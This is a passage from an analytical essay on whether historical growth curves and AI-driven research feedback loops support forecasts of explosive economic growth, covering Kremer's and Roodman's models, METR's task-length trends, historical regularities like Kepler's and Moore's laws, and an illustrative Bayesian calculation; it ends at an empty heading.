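Kremer's simple model keeps income at subsistence by assuming that population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology. His fuller model limits how fast population can grow. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep up, which happens only if people are somewhat richer and more of their children survive. Income therefore rises slowly. Beyond a certain income, people start having fewer children because schooling becomes more valuable and time spent raising children costs more in lost wages. Population growth then falls behind technology, income rises faster, and births fall further.

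The acceleration of population thus eventually causes its own end, which fitting von Foerster's curve more carefully could not have revealed. Kremer published in 1993, well after births had fallen, so he was explaining a known fact rather than predicting it. But the explanation did help him interpret ambiguous data. A Chow test checks whether separate regressions before and after a date fit much better than one regression for the whole period. When he weighted the data for the length of each interval, the test gave little evidence of a break in 1970. He still thought population growth had changed in kind, because rising incomes were holding it down, whereas wars and epidemics had caused the earlier shortfalls.

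The break also changes what the mechanism predicts for output. Once extra output no longer produces extra people, population grows at some rate n for reasons of its own, and if φ is below 1, technology settles at a steady growth rate:

growth rate of A = ψ × n / (1 − φ)

Kremer inferred a ψ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4 by combining the historical exponent of about 1 with productivity growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1% in modern research-intensive economies. With these values, technology grows twice as fast as population, and it eventually stops growing if population does. The mechanism that implied acceleration for thousands of years therefore now implies a slowdown, even though the nature of ideas hasn't changed. Someone who accepts this explanation of the old curve should not extend it unless something else now drives technology the way population growth did.

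### Machines in place of people

Advanced AI might restore the feedback between output and research. Children take about twenty years to raise, and their parents decide how many to have for reasons that have little to do with research. Companies can build computers in months, and they build more when they expect to profit from them. If software running on those computers could do the work of researchers, more output would again produce more research, which would in turn raise output.

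Roodman illustrates the loop with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each stock rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Technology and the other inputs have all tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth. The example assumes that people can use output to buy more labor. That was roughly true in the Malthusian past, and AI would make it true again.

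Economists already have considerable evidence against this loop. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors showed in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and keeping productivity growth steady across the American economy has required ever more research effort. Their estimate for the whole economy corresponds to a φ of about −2, far below Kremer's 0.4. The estimates differ partly because Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort, which has grown much faster than population, which Kremer used.

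A low φ makes acceleration harder but doesn't rule it out. If machines can do all production and research, output accelerates without limit when ψ − γ × (1 − φ) is greater than zero, where γ is the share of inputs, such as land, that nobody can make more of. This is the same condition as in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people. If ψ is 1 and φ is −2, the expression equals 0.7 when γ is a tenth and zero when γ is a third. Whether the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas prevents acceleration therefore depends on the share of inputs that machines cannot reproduce.

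The assumption that machines can do everything is also the easiest to attack. Suppose they do 90% of research instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. Research then goes ten times as fast, and better machines can't raise that number. This is a large one-time speedup, but it doesn't complete the feedback loop. If people do only 1%, the limit is a hundred times the old speed, and if they do none, there is no limit. Defenders of the AI argument must therefore explain how machines would take over the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as judging which questions are worth asking or running experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

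Physical limits will eventually stop any such process. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He also notes that inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not very large output. The ultimate physical limits may be too remote to matter for a forecast of 30% growth. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the earth as people use, so energy supply does not obviously prevent an economy fourteen times its 2019 size. The time needed to build the power stations, mines and factories is a more serious constraint.

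### Estimates of the AI research loop

The abstract argument leaves open whether the loop is strong enough in practice. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition and insert the available data. They concentrate on a narrow loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce the next AI. They ask whether progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that:

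return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. They measure capability by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort in turn, which works out at about 15% more effective research per point.

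The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

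Other figures that they cite would change the answer. A survey of technical workers by the research organization METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and one estimate has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. Inserting these into the formula, and leaving the growth of research effort as it was, gives the following strengths for the loop, where anything above 1 is self-sustaining:

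| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Three of the four combinations fall below the threshold. All four treat a gain in human work as an equal gain in total research, a generous assumption because research also needs computing power for experiments. But an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, so the loop could cross the threshold soon even though their best estimate is below it.

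Crossing that threshold would not guarantee an economic explosion. The same authors expect growth spurts, because AI may improve some parts of the research process faster than others. A software routine that already runs at half its theoretical maximum can only double in efficiency, and after that the parts that AI cannot improve limit the rate of progress. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments would also weaken the feedback loop. AI might also become much better at narrow tasks that computers can check, such as optimizing code, without improving nearly as much at other work in the economy.

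A forecast of world output needs an estimate of how much the economy grows when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this growth in a larger version of their model, where it strengthens the loop by paying for more chips and data, but they found little direct evidence about its size. In one survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is far below growth of 30% a year, although executives have no special knowledge of what future systems will do.

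*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related result with a quantity modeled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder. When it is above 1, small improvements amplify one another from each generation of AI to the next. AI development can cross this threshold before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast without any such feedback, for instance because companies are spending more. So even a curve that fits AI progress very well would be a poor guide to whether improvements have begun to amplify one another. Direct measurements of how much each model contributes to building the next would be far more useful.

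### Steady growth needs an explanation too

Most of these objections count against explosive growth, but Roodman argues that they don't make steady growth the safe assumption, because steady growth has no good mechanism either. In Robert Solow's standard model of the 1950s, output settles at a constant growth rate because the model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the economy does. If technology and labor instead respond to investment, as capital does, the economy almost always speeds up toward infinity or dwindles instead of growing steadily.

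Charles Jones has offered the best candidate for a cause, population growth, which appears in the formula for steady technological progress. But American population growth fell by about three-quarters between the 1820s and the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at nearly the same average rate. Jones can reply that ideas come from the whole world, and that rising education and a growing share of people in research made up for slower population growth. This is plausible, but it means that growth stayed steady because several changes happened to offset one another, and a country cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research forever. This explanation therefore gives no reason to expect another century of 2% annual growth in income per person.

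A forecast of steady growth therefore needs a mechanism just as a forecast of explosive growth does, unless it covers only the near future. We can expect next year's growth to resemble last year's as long as its causes, whatever they are, change slowly, but to expect the same growth in 2100 we need to know what those causes are.

### What the old series still supports

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers what would follow if better data showed that growth had not accelerated in the past. He answers that his overall argument would be somewhat weaker, but that the theoretical case for AI-driven growth would remain, because most growth models imply explosive growth if machines can do all research and all production. This seems about right, and it indicates that the case now depends little on the old series. The historical and theoretical arguments still share some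 premises, namely that ideas are nonrival and that more minds looking for them find more. To the extent that the record and the isolated regions support those premises, they support the AI argument too.

Historical growth data cannot support the premise that AI adds, that machines can replace people in research, because people did the research in every economy the data cover. For the same reason, the data contain no evidence about how many tasks would be hard to automate or how fast companies could build the machines. The data also cannot show when the AI loop would start. The fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047 because of how output grew when extra output still led to more people, but the AI loop would start whenever machines became good enough, which might be earlier, later or never. If the two dates turned out to be close, it would be a coincidence. The argument for explosive growth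 this century now depends almost entirely on the mechanism, which has to be judged on evidence about AI research and automation.

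## Curves projected without a known mechanism

People have often relied on regularities before anyone could explain them. Astronomers used Kepler's third law for more than sixty years before Newton derived it, and chip makers planned around Moore's law with only a partial idea of why it held. Other regularities fitted the known cases closely and then failed. Comparing the successes with the failures shows whether it is too strict to require a known mechanism before projecting a curve, and which features make a curve without one safer to project.

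### Two rules about the planets

Johannes Kepler published his third law in 1619. If we measure distances in units of the earth's distance from the sun, and time in years, it is:

time to orbit the sun = distance^1.5

Kepler's third law has one adjustable parameter for each central body, which equals 1 for the sun when periods are in years and distances are in astronomical units. The exponent could count as a second parameter, since Kepler chose it after seeing the data for six planets. He thought a force from the rotating sun pushed the planets around. That mechanism was wrong, but astronomers kept using the law after rejecting his explanation.

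In 1643 the astronomer Godfried Wendelen noticed that Jupiter's four large moons follow the same power. In modern figures, Callisto is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io is, so its orbit should take 9.43 times as long, and it does. The moons of Saturn that astronomers discovered between 1655 and 1684 fit as well. All of this came before Newton's explanation. Among the later planets, Neptune is 30.07 times as far from the sun as the earth and should take 164.9 years to go around. It takes 164.8. (The later cases are less independent than they look, because astronomers after Newton used his theory to work out the distances.)

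The Titius–Bode rule concerns the distances themselves. Johann Titius stated it in 1766 and Johann Bode made it famous:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Venus has n = 0, the earth 1, Mars 2, Jupiter 4 and Saturn 5. No known planet had n = 3. Mercury gets 0.4 with nothing added, although the next value down the sequence, n = −1, would put it at 0.55. The formula therefore has three adjustable numbers, and its users also allowed themselves an exception for Mercury and an empty place, all to describe six planets. Three later discoveries tested it:

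| Body | Discovered | Distance from the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The rule correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres before they were discovered, and the match with Uranus encouraged astronomers to organize a search for the missing planet between Mars and Jupiter. The match with Ceres is less impressive because the point halfway between Mars and Jupiter on a logarithmic scale is 2.81 AU, so anyone who expected roughly even spacing on that scale would have done as well. The rule overestimated Neptune's distance by 29%.

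Neptune's discovery also shows that a mechanism can support predictions that the rule could not. Uranus had been straying from its calculated path, and Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Both began by assuming a distance close to the Titius–Bode value. That distance was badly wrong, but astronomers in Berlin found the planet within about one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

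Jupiter's moons distinguish the Titius–Bode rule from Kepler's law more clearly than the planets do. The Titius–Bode sequence, scaled to start at Io, predicts that the next three moons orbit at 10.3, 14.8 and 23.6 times Jupiter's radius. Their actual distances are 9.4, 15.0 and 26.3. Two of these predictions are off by about 10%, whereas Kepler's law is off by about 0.1% for the same moons.

### Moore's law

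In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year since 1959. He projected another ten years of annual doubling, from about 64 components to 65,000. This curve has two adjustable parameters, a starting level and a doubling time. The projection covered more doublings than the record did, and it turned out roughly right. In 1975 Moore revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 51 years.

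Engineers partly understood why Moore's law held. For a long time, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, and companies set their development schedules by the trend, which helped it continue. But each doubling took more and more effort, judging by the eighteenfold rise in the number of chip researchers.

Whether transistor counts still double every two years depends on what we count. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, more than twice as many as the H100, but it consists of two pieces of silicon joined together. Each piece has 104 billion, 30% more than the H100 had two years earlier. The manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometer process at the end of 2025, and by its own figures that process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than one it had introduced two years earlier. The number of transistors per packaged product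 still doubles every two years, but the number per unit area, the measure closest to shrinking transistors, no longer does. Some related trends ended much sooner, such as the rapid rise in processor clock speeds, which stopped around 2005.

### The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

The best-known current example comes from METR, which tests AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025 METR fitted an exponential curve, which has two adjustable parameters, to the horizons of systems released since 2019 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which argues for a rival hypothesis, reports that the fit had an R² of 0.98, meaning that release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

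An R² that high is weaker evidence for an exponential than it sounds. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a curve grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a finite date. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of twelve such doublings, with no noise, still has an R² of 0.97.

In the first year of new data, horizons kept growing, but faster than the trend projected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there gives roughly three hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for that system as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, all of it above the projection.

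There were earlier signs of a speed-up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time varied greatly with the starting year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the confidence intervals for two of the periods. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings:

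| Systems included | Doubling time | 95% interval | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | | 1.7 years |

METR soon began to run out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and the rest had only estimated times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the series, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added the warning when it added Claude Mythos Preview, the last system to enter that version of the series.

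In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated set of METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

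*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines whether the trend is real, which is separate from whether it measures the right thing. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

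Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept the exponential as an empirical pattern but question the scale. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a system needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both steps are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. They add that tasks longer than the present ones could be unusually easy or hard for their length, which would bend the curve for reasons that have little to do with AI progress.

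Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and rarely involve other people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal company data to estimate that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations imply.

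The same kind of data can look more favorable at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Such growth continues outside METR's test suite, although from a much lower starting point.

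### An exponential or a faster curve

METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits to the time horizons of systems released up to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the others. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because the data show no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. But most of the apparent acceleration came after that comparison. The horizon may have grown exponentially at one rate until about 2024 and at a faster rate afterward, or each doubling may take less time than the last.

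The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish an exponential from a curve whose doublings get shorter. If the horizon now doubles in four months, the next four doublings take 16 months on an exponential, and just under 14 if each is 10% shorter than the one before. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at that rate, so a two-month difference can't be detected. But after 40 months the exponential has risen about a thousandfold, while the faster curve has reached infinity.

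METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI speeds up the company's research, provides some further evidence for the faster curve. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

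In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we cannot tell from a single change in rate whether the acceleration will compound. The industrial revolution poses the same problem for growth curves.

An infinite time horizon is a less absurd prediction than infinite output. It would mean that a system had a 50% chance of completing a task of any length, and people already finish projects that last for decades.

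### What separates the successes from the failures

Five features seem to favor a projection. The table gives a rough score for each case:

| Feature | Kepler's law | Titius–Bode rule | Moore's law | Task length | Output hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent instances | Yes, in several systems | No, one system | Partly, one industry | Partly, a few companies | No, one world economy |
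| Correct predictions made in advance | Yes | Two, then a clear miss | Yes, after one change of rate | Direction right, speed too low | Mostly wrong |
| Same result in different parts of the record | Yes | Roughly, except Mercury | Roughly, until recently | No | Doubtful |
| Short projection relative to the record | No | No | Not in 1965, but later | Yes, for the next few doublings | Depends on the scale |
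| No approach to an impossible value | Yes | Yes | For many decades | Yes, if exponential | No |

Deriving five features from four earlier cases risks overfitting, and these cases are famous because of how they turned out. The features deserve some trust mainly because each has a separate justification. For example, independent instances make accidental agreement less likely, and a prediction made in advance cannot have been fitted to the data used to test it.

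Some considerations matter more than others in judging whether a curve will continue to hold. One or two good forecasts are weak evidence, since the Titius–Bode rule made them and still failed. A curve can also hold far beyond the data it was based on. Kepler's law holds for Neptune, which is three times as far from the Sun as Saturn, the most distant planet he knew. Kepler's law differed from the Titius–Bode rule chiefly because it also held, with great precision, for separate systems of moons. Moore's law never had such support, but engineers could check it every couple of years and easily change their plans when it slowed.

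### Scoring the output hyperbola

The hyperbola's greatest weakness is its shortage of independent instances. The doublings of output are not independent of each other, because they all belong to one connected history and many of the early ones rest on the same few estimates. Kremer's isolated regions are the closest equivalent to Jupiter's moons. They can be ranked by technological development, but the ranking cannot show that growth in each region followed the same exponent.

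How well these curves have predicted later growth depends on how much precision is expected. A forecaster in 1700 who projected accelerating growth would have been right about the next two centuries, and more accurate than anyone who projected the growth rate of the previous two. The method has since failed for population, and output growth has not risen since 1960 as the curve implies. METR's trend was also far off in its first year, but growth was faster than the fitted curve, so the miss was not evidence against continued growth.

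The hyperbola's score for stability is the most open to dispute. Roodman's exponent lies between 0.43 and 0.63 in all four versions of his series, a smaller relative spread than that of METR's doubling times, so the hyperbola looks fairly stable by that comparison. But every version includes the industrial period, and Garfinkel could not clearly establish a positive exponent from the population data before it. A skeptic will therefore mark the curve down for instability, and a defender can reply that the older data are too poor to reveal a stable exponent even if one existed.

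The length of the projection can even count in the curve's favor when it is measured by the size of the economy. On a logarithmic scale, explosive growth would extend the range of recorded sizes by only a quarter, whereas the discovery of Neptune extended the range of planetary distances known to Kepler by more than a third. But the forecast is about growth rates, and the projection is much longer when measured by those.

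The output curve's approach to an impossible value is harder to excuse, because the curve takes only about six years to go from growth of 30% a year to infinity. Defenders can say that they use the curve only up to 30%. Moore's law also had to end somewhere, and it was useful for half a century first. But an exponential can approach its limit over decades, during which a forecaster can rely on it and watch for signs of trouble.

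## How far a fit should change belief in a coming acceleration

The output hyperbola rests on few independent instances and has predicted recent growth badly, but it describes the long record far better than a constant growth rate does. That better fit should count as some evidence for explosive growth, but how much it should raise someone's probability depends on which other hypotheses they take seriously and on several quantities that no fit can measure.

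### Scores and probabilities

AIC estimates how well a family's best-fitting curve will predict. Statisticians sometimes turn the scores into Akaike weights, which add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e^(−d/2), where d is the gap between a family's score and the best score. The line scored 28 and the parabola scored 28.5, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.44. The weights would add up to 1 even if both families were false, so they are not the probabilities that each family is true.

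Roodman's model of long-run growth beats his exponential model by at least 35 points on AIC, which gives it a weight above 99.9999% if those are the only two candidates. But when he tests his model alone, the same data count against it, because its errors aren't independent. A weight close to 1 shows only that a model is much better than its rivals, so the model may still be poor.

The weights also depend on the list of candidates. If included, the grue-like family in which growth jumps to 30% in 2040 would get the same weight as the ordinary exponential family, although the two imply very different growth rates for 2050. We can prefer one only if we thought it more probable before looking at the fit.

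### The chance that the model is wrong

Roodman's preferred fit puts the probability that output never explodes at about 10^−69. At today's output, the growth term in his equation so outweighs depreciation that almost no run of bad luck could prevent the explosion. His fit to all the data since 1 million BCE puts the probability at 5 × 10^−139. These estimates come from two versions of one model, starting from the same 2019 output, yet they differ by about seventy powers of ten, and neither can be a sensible degree of belief about the world.

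Both numbers leave out model uncertainty, the chance that the equation itself is wrong. A fuller calculation would be:

P(no explosion) = P(model right) × 10^−69 + P(model wrong) × P(no explosion if the model is wrong)

If the model has only a 1% chance of being wrong, and an explosion has a 50% chance if it is wrong, the probability of no explosion is 0.5%. The 10^−69 is negligible, so the answer depends on the chance that the model is wrong and the chance of no explosion if it is. The fit does not supply either of them.

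A 1% chance of error is also much too low. Roodman considers two explanations for why his fit to the full record made the economy's takeoff so improbable. Perhaps the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky, as any species able to study its own economic growth would have to be. Or perhaps the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". Its prediction of infinite output is certainly false, so the claim to assess is the weaker one that growth will pass 30% a year.

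### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine several uncertain hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. We update it by multiplying it by the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, then dividing by the sum of these products across all the hypotheses.

Consider three hypotheses about world output:

- *One accelerating law.* Growth rises with size, now as in the past, with a good deal of noise.
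- *A series of phases.* Growth stays roughly constant for a long time and then jumps.
- *An acceleration that has ended.* Output followed the accelerating curve until about 1960, and then growth stopped rising with size.

The priors describe someone's beliefs before taking account of growth since 1960. All the numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of slow growth since 1960 | Product | Updated probability | Probability of explosive growth by 2100 |
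|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerating law | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% | 0.9 |
| A series of phases | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 26% | 0.3 |
| Acceleration has ended | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 68% | 0.05 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a 17% probability of explosive growth by 2100. Before seeing the slow growth, the same person would have said 38%. If the priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the updated probabilities are 23%, 46% and 31%, and the probability of explosive growth is 36%.

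The second set of priors differs from the first only in moving 0.3 from the ended acceleration to the continuing law, which more than doubles the answer. But the two hypotheses describe exactly the same curve up to 1960, so they fit the first twelve thousand years equally well. Better ancient data, or a better method of fitting them, would not help us decide how to divide the prior between the two hypotheses.

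Changing one input at a time, starting from the first set of priors, shows which of them matter:

| Change | Can a fit inform it? | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17% |
| The accelerating law makes explosive growth certain (0.9 becomes 1) | Yes | 17% |
| Slow growth since 1960 is less surprising on that law (0.1 becomes 0.3) | Partly, through the size of the noise | 25% |
| The old record favors a smooth curve over phases by ten to one | Yes | 13% |
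| A new phase by 2100 is much less likely (0.3 becomes 0.015) | Hardly | 10% |
| An ended acceleration is more likely to restart (0.05 becomes 0.2) | No | 27% |

Raising the accelerating law's own confidence to certainty adds about half a percentage point. This is why the 10^−69 can be ignored in practice.

Strong new evidence that growth accelerated smoothly before 1960 would lower the probability of explosive growth, because it would shift probability away from the hypothesis that growth came in phases, and most of it would go to the hypothesis that a smooth acceleration has already ended. This result depends on the priors, and with the second set the same evidence raises the probability from 36% to about 41%. Still, anyone arguing from a smooth past to an explosive future first has to explain why growth has not kept accelerating over the last sixty years.

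The list of hypotheses is an assumption too. Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data apply to every long-run fit, but his skepticism is also more general. Economic history seems so complex and varied to him that he would be surprised if one variable, some noise and a few stable parameters could describe it. Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, he thinks the most likely is that growth within each era followed no simple curve and only stayed under some rough ceiling. He suspects that we may be very ignorant. This is a good reason to distrust all three rows of the table, but it doesn't make explosive growth improbable, since someone who doesn't know how growth works can't be confident that it will stay at 3%.

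### A great change in growth

Writers on long-run growth often conflate three conclusions: that growth may change greatly, that it will accelerate by a certain date, and that AI will be the cause. The long record supports the first much better than the other two.

Roodman mostly draws this modest conclusion himself. He distinguishes an inside view, based on the details of a case, from an outside view, based on how often similar cases turned out one way or another. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view to an inside one. Here the inside view is that population growth will slow, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman offers his curve as an outside view that should challenge this expectation without replacing it. He suggests the infinities may mean the human economy is inherently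 unstable and could either grow enormously or collapse.

The best use of the fit is to cast doubt on any forecast that treats the present growth rate as permanent. Most of the model's flaws don't affect this use, because the growth rate rose about a hundredfold between 5000 BCE and the twentieth century, whether smoothly or in jumps. Support for the possibility of collapse comes mainly from a separate simulation in which growth uses up natural resources and from general knowledge of dangers such as nuclear war, and the fit adds little to it.

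Karnofsky uses the record in a similar way in his "most important century" series, which argues that AI able to automate science and technology could make this century the most important in history. He expects some readers to object that such AI would break a long pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it faces a very high burden of proof. He replies that growth has not been constant over the long run. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he says this reply works whether growth accelerated continuously or went through a series of phases, although phases would make it a bit weaker. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post on transformative AI (TAI), takes much the same position, advising against using the model to predict TAI but recommending it as an answer to people who call TAI unprecedented or give it a low prior.

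In the illustrative example, someone certain that the acceleration had ended would put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 5%. Someone who spread their belief over the three hypotheses would put it at 17%, which is still well below even odds. That increase is worth making, and it's roughly as much as the reply to the objection can justify.

If better data showed no acceleration, Karnofsky would also have to replace the projection of infinite output this century. His best guess is that a projection based on growth phases would still show a good chance of explosive growth, though he concedes there is no strong reason for phases to follow a regular pattern. This fallback assumes more than his reply to the objection, because it depends on a view about when the next phase will come.

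### A date for the acceleration

A smooth accelerating law and a series of phases imply different ways for an explosion to begin. Under the smooth law, there is no regime change. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, whatever the size of the economy. The industrial revolution was ordinary movement along the curve, and an explosion in the 2040s would be further movement along it. The smooth fit is therefore not evidence that a third revolution is due. The curve gives a date only because it assumes that the process has not changed.

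A phase model does predict a regime change, but from only two past transitions, or three if we count Hanson's comparison with the growth of animal brains. The chance of another depends heavily on whether we measure the time between transitions in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in ten thousand years average one every five thousand, which would make the chance of another between now and 2100 about 1.5%. Measured in doublings, Hanson's hunting and farming phases lasted 8.9 and 7.6, an average of about eight. At 3% growth, output will double about three more times by 2100. If a transition is equally likely during every doubling, the chance of one by then is about 32%.

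The second figure is close to the 0.3 in the example, and using the first would cut the example's answer to 10%. Doublings are probably the better measure if a new phase becomes possible only when the economy is large enough, as Hanson suggests. But that is an assumption about causes, and two cases are too few to test it.

Hanson's forecast holds only if growth comes in phases and the next transition resembles earlier ones. He accepts that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits, which would rule out any faster phase. The forecast is hard to dismiss because even a very mild version of it is dramatic. A later version of his paper, which Karnofsky quotes, considers a phase in which output doubles only every two years but does so twenty times, more than in any earlier phase. Such a phase would multiply output a millionfold in forty years. Hanson has therefore shown that another transition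 would be enormous if it resembled the old ones even loosely, but not that one is likely.

Davidson analyzed Roodman's model closely while writing his own report on explosive growth. At first he thought it deserved more weight than standard forecasts over the long run, because it used more data and explained growth instead of assuming it. He changed his mind for two reasons. The first is that growth theory and the fall in birth rates, he argues, together explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since. Roodman's model in effect assumes that higher output still leads to a larger population. That link broke around 1880, and models without it fit the modern period better.

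The other reason is that the model starts from the wrong growth rate. Its median forecast for 2020 was 7%, while income per person in the leading economies was growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to about 24%. The model therefore starts halfway to explosive growth, and the half it skips is the slower one.

A short calculation shows the effect on the date. Ignoring noise, the time a hyperbola needs to go from a growth rate g to 30% is:

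years = (1/g − 1/0.30) / B

With B at 0.55, this gives dates close to the medians that Davidson reports from his simulations:

| Growth rate in 2020 | Year of 30% growth by the formula | Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as the model predicts | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5%, recent world growth | 2066 | About 2075 |
| 2%, income per person in leading economies | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Davidson would trust the dates from the lower starting rate more than the original one, though he doesn't claim that the change makes the model better, since the recent past may have been unusually slow. The test is generous to the model because it keeps the accelerating law and changes only the starting point, but the date still moves by thirty to seventy years. He concludes that the model shows something big could happen but is otherwise not very informative.

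### AI as the cause

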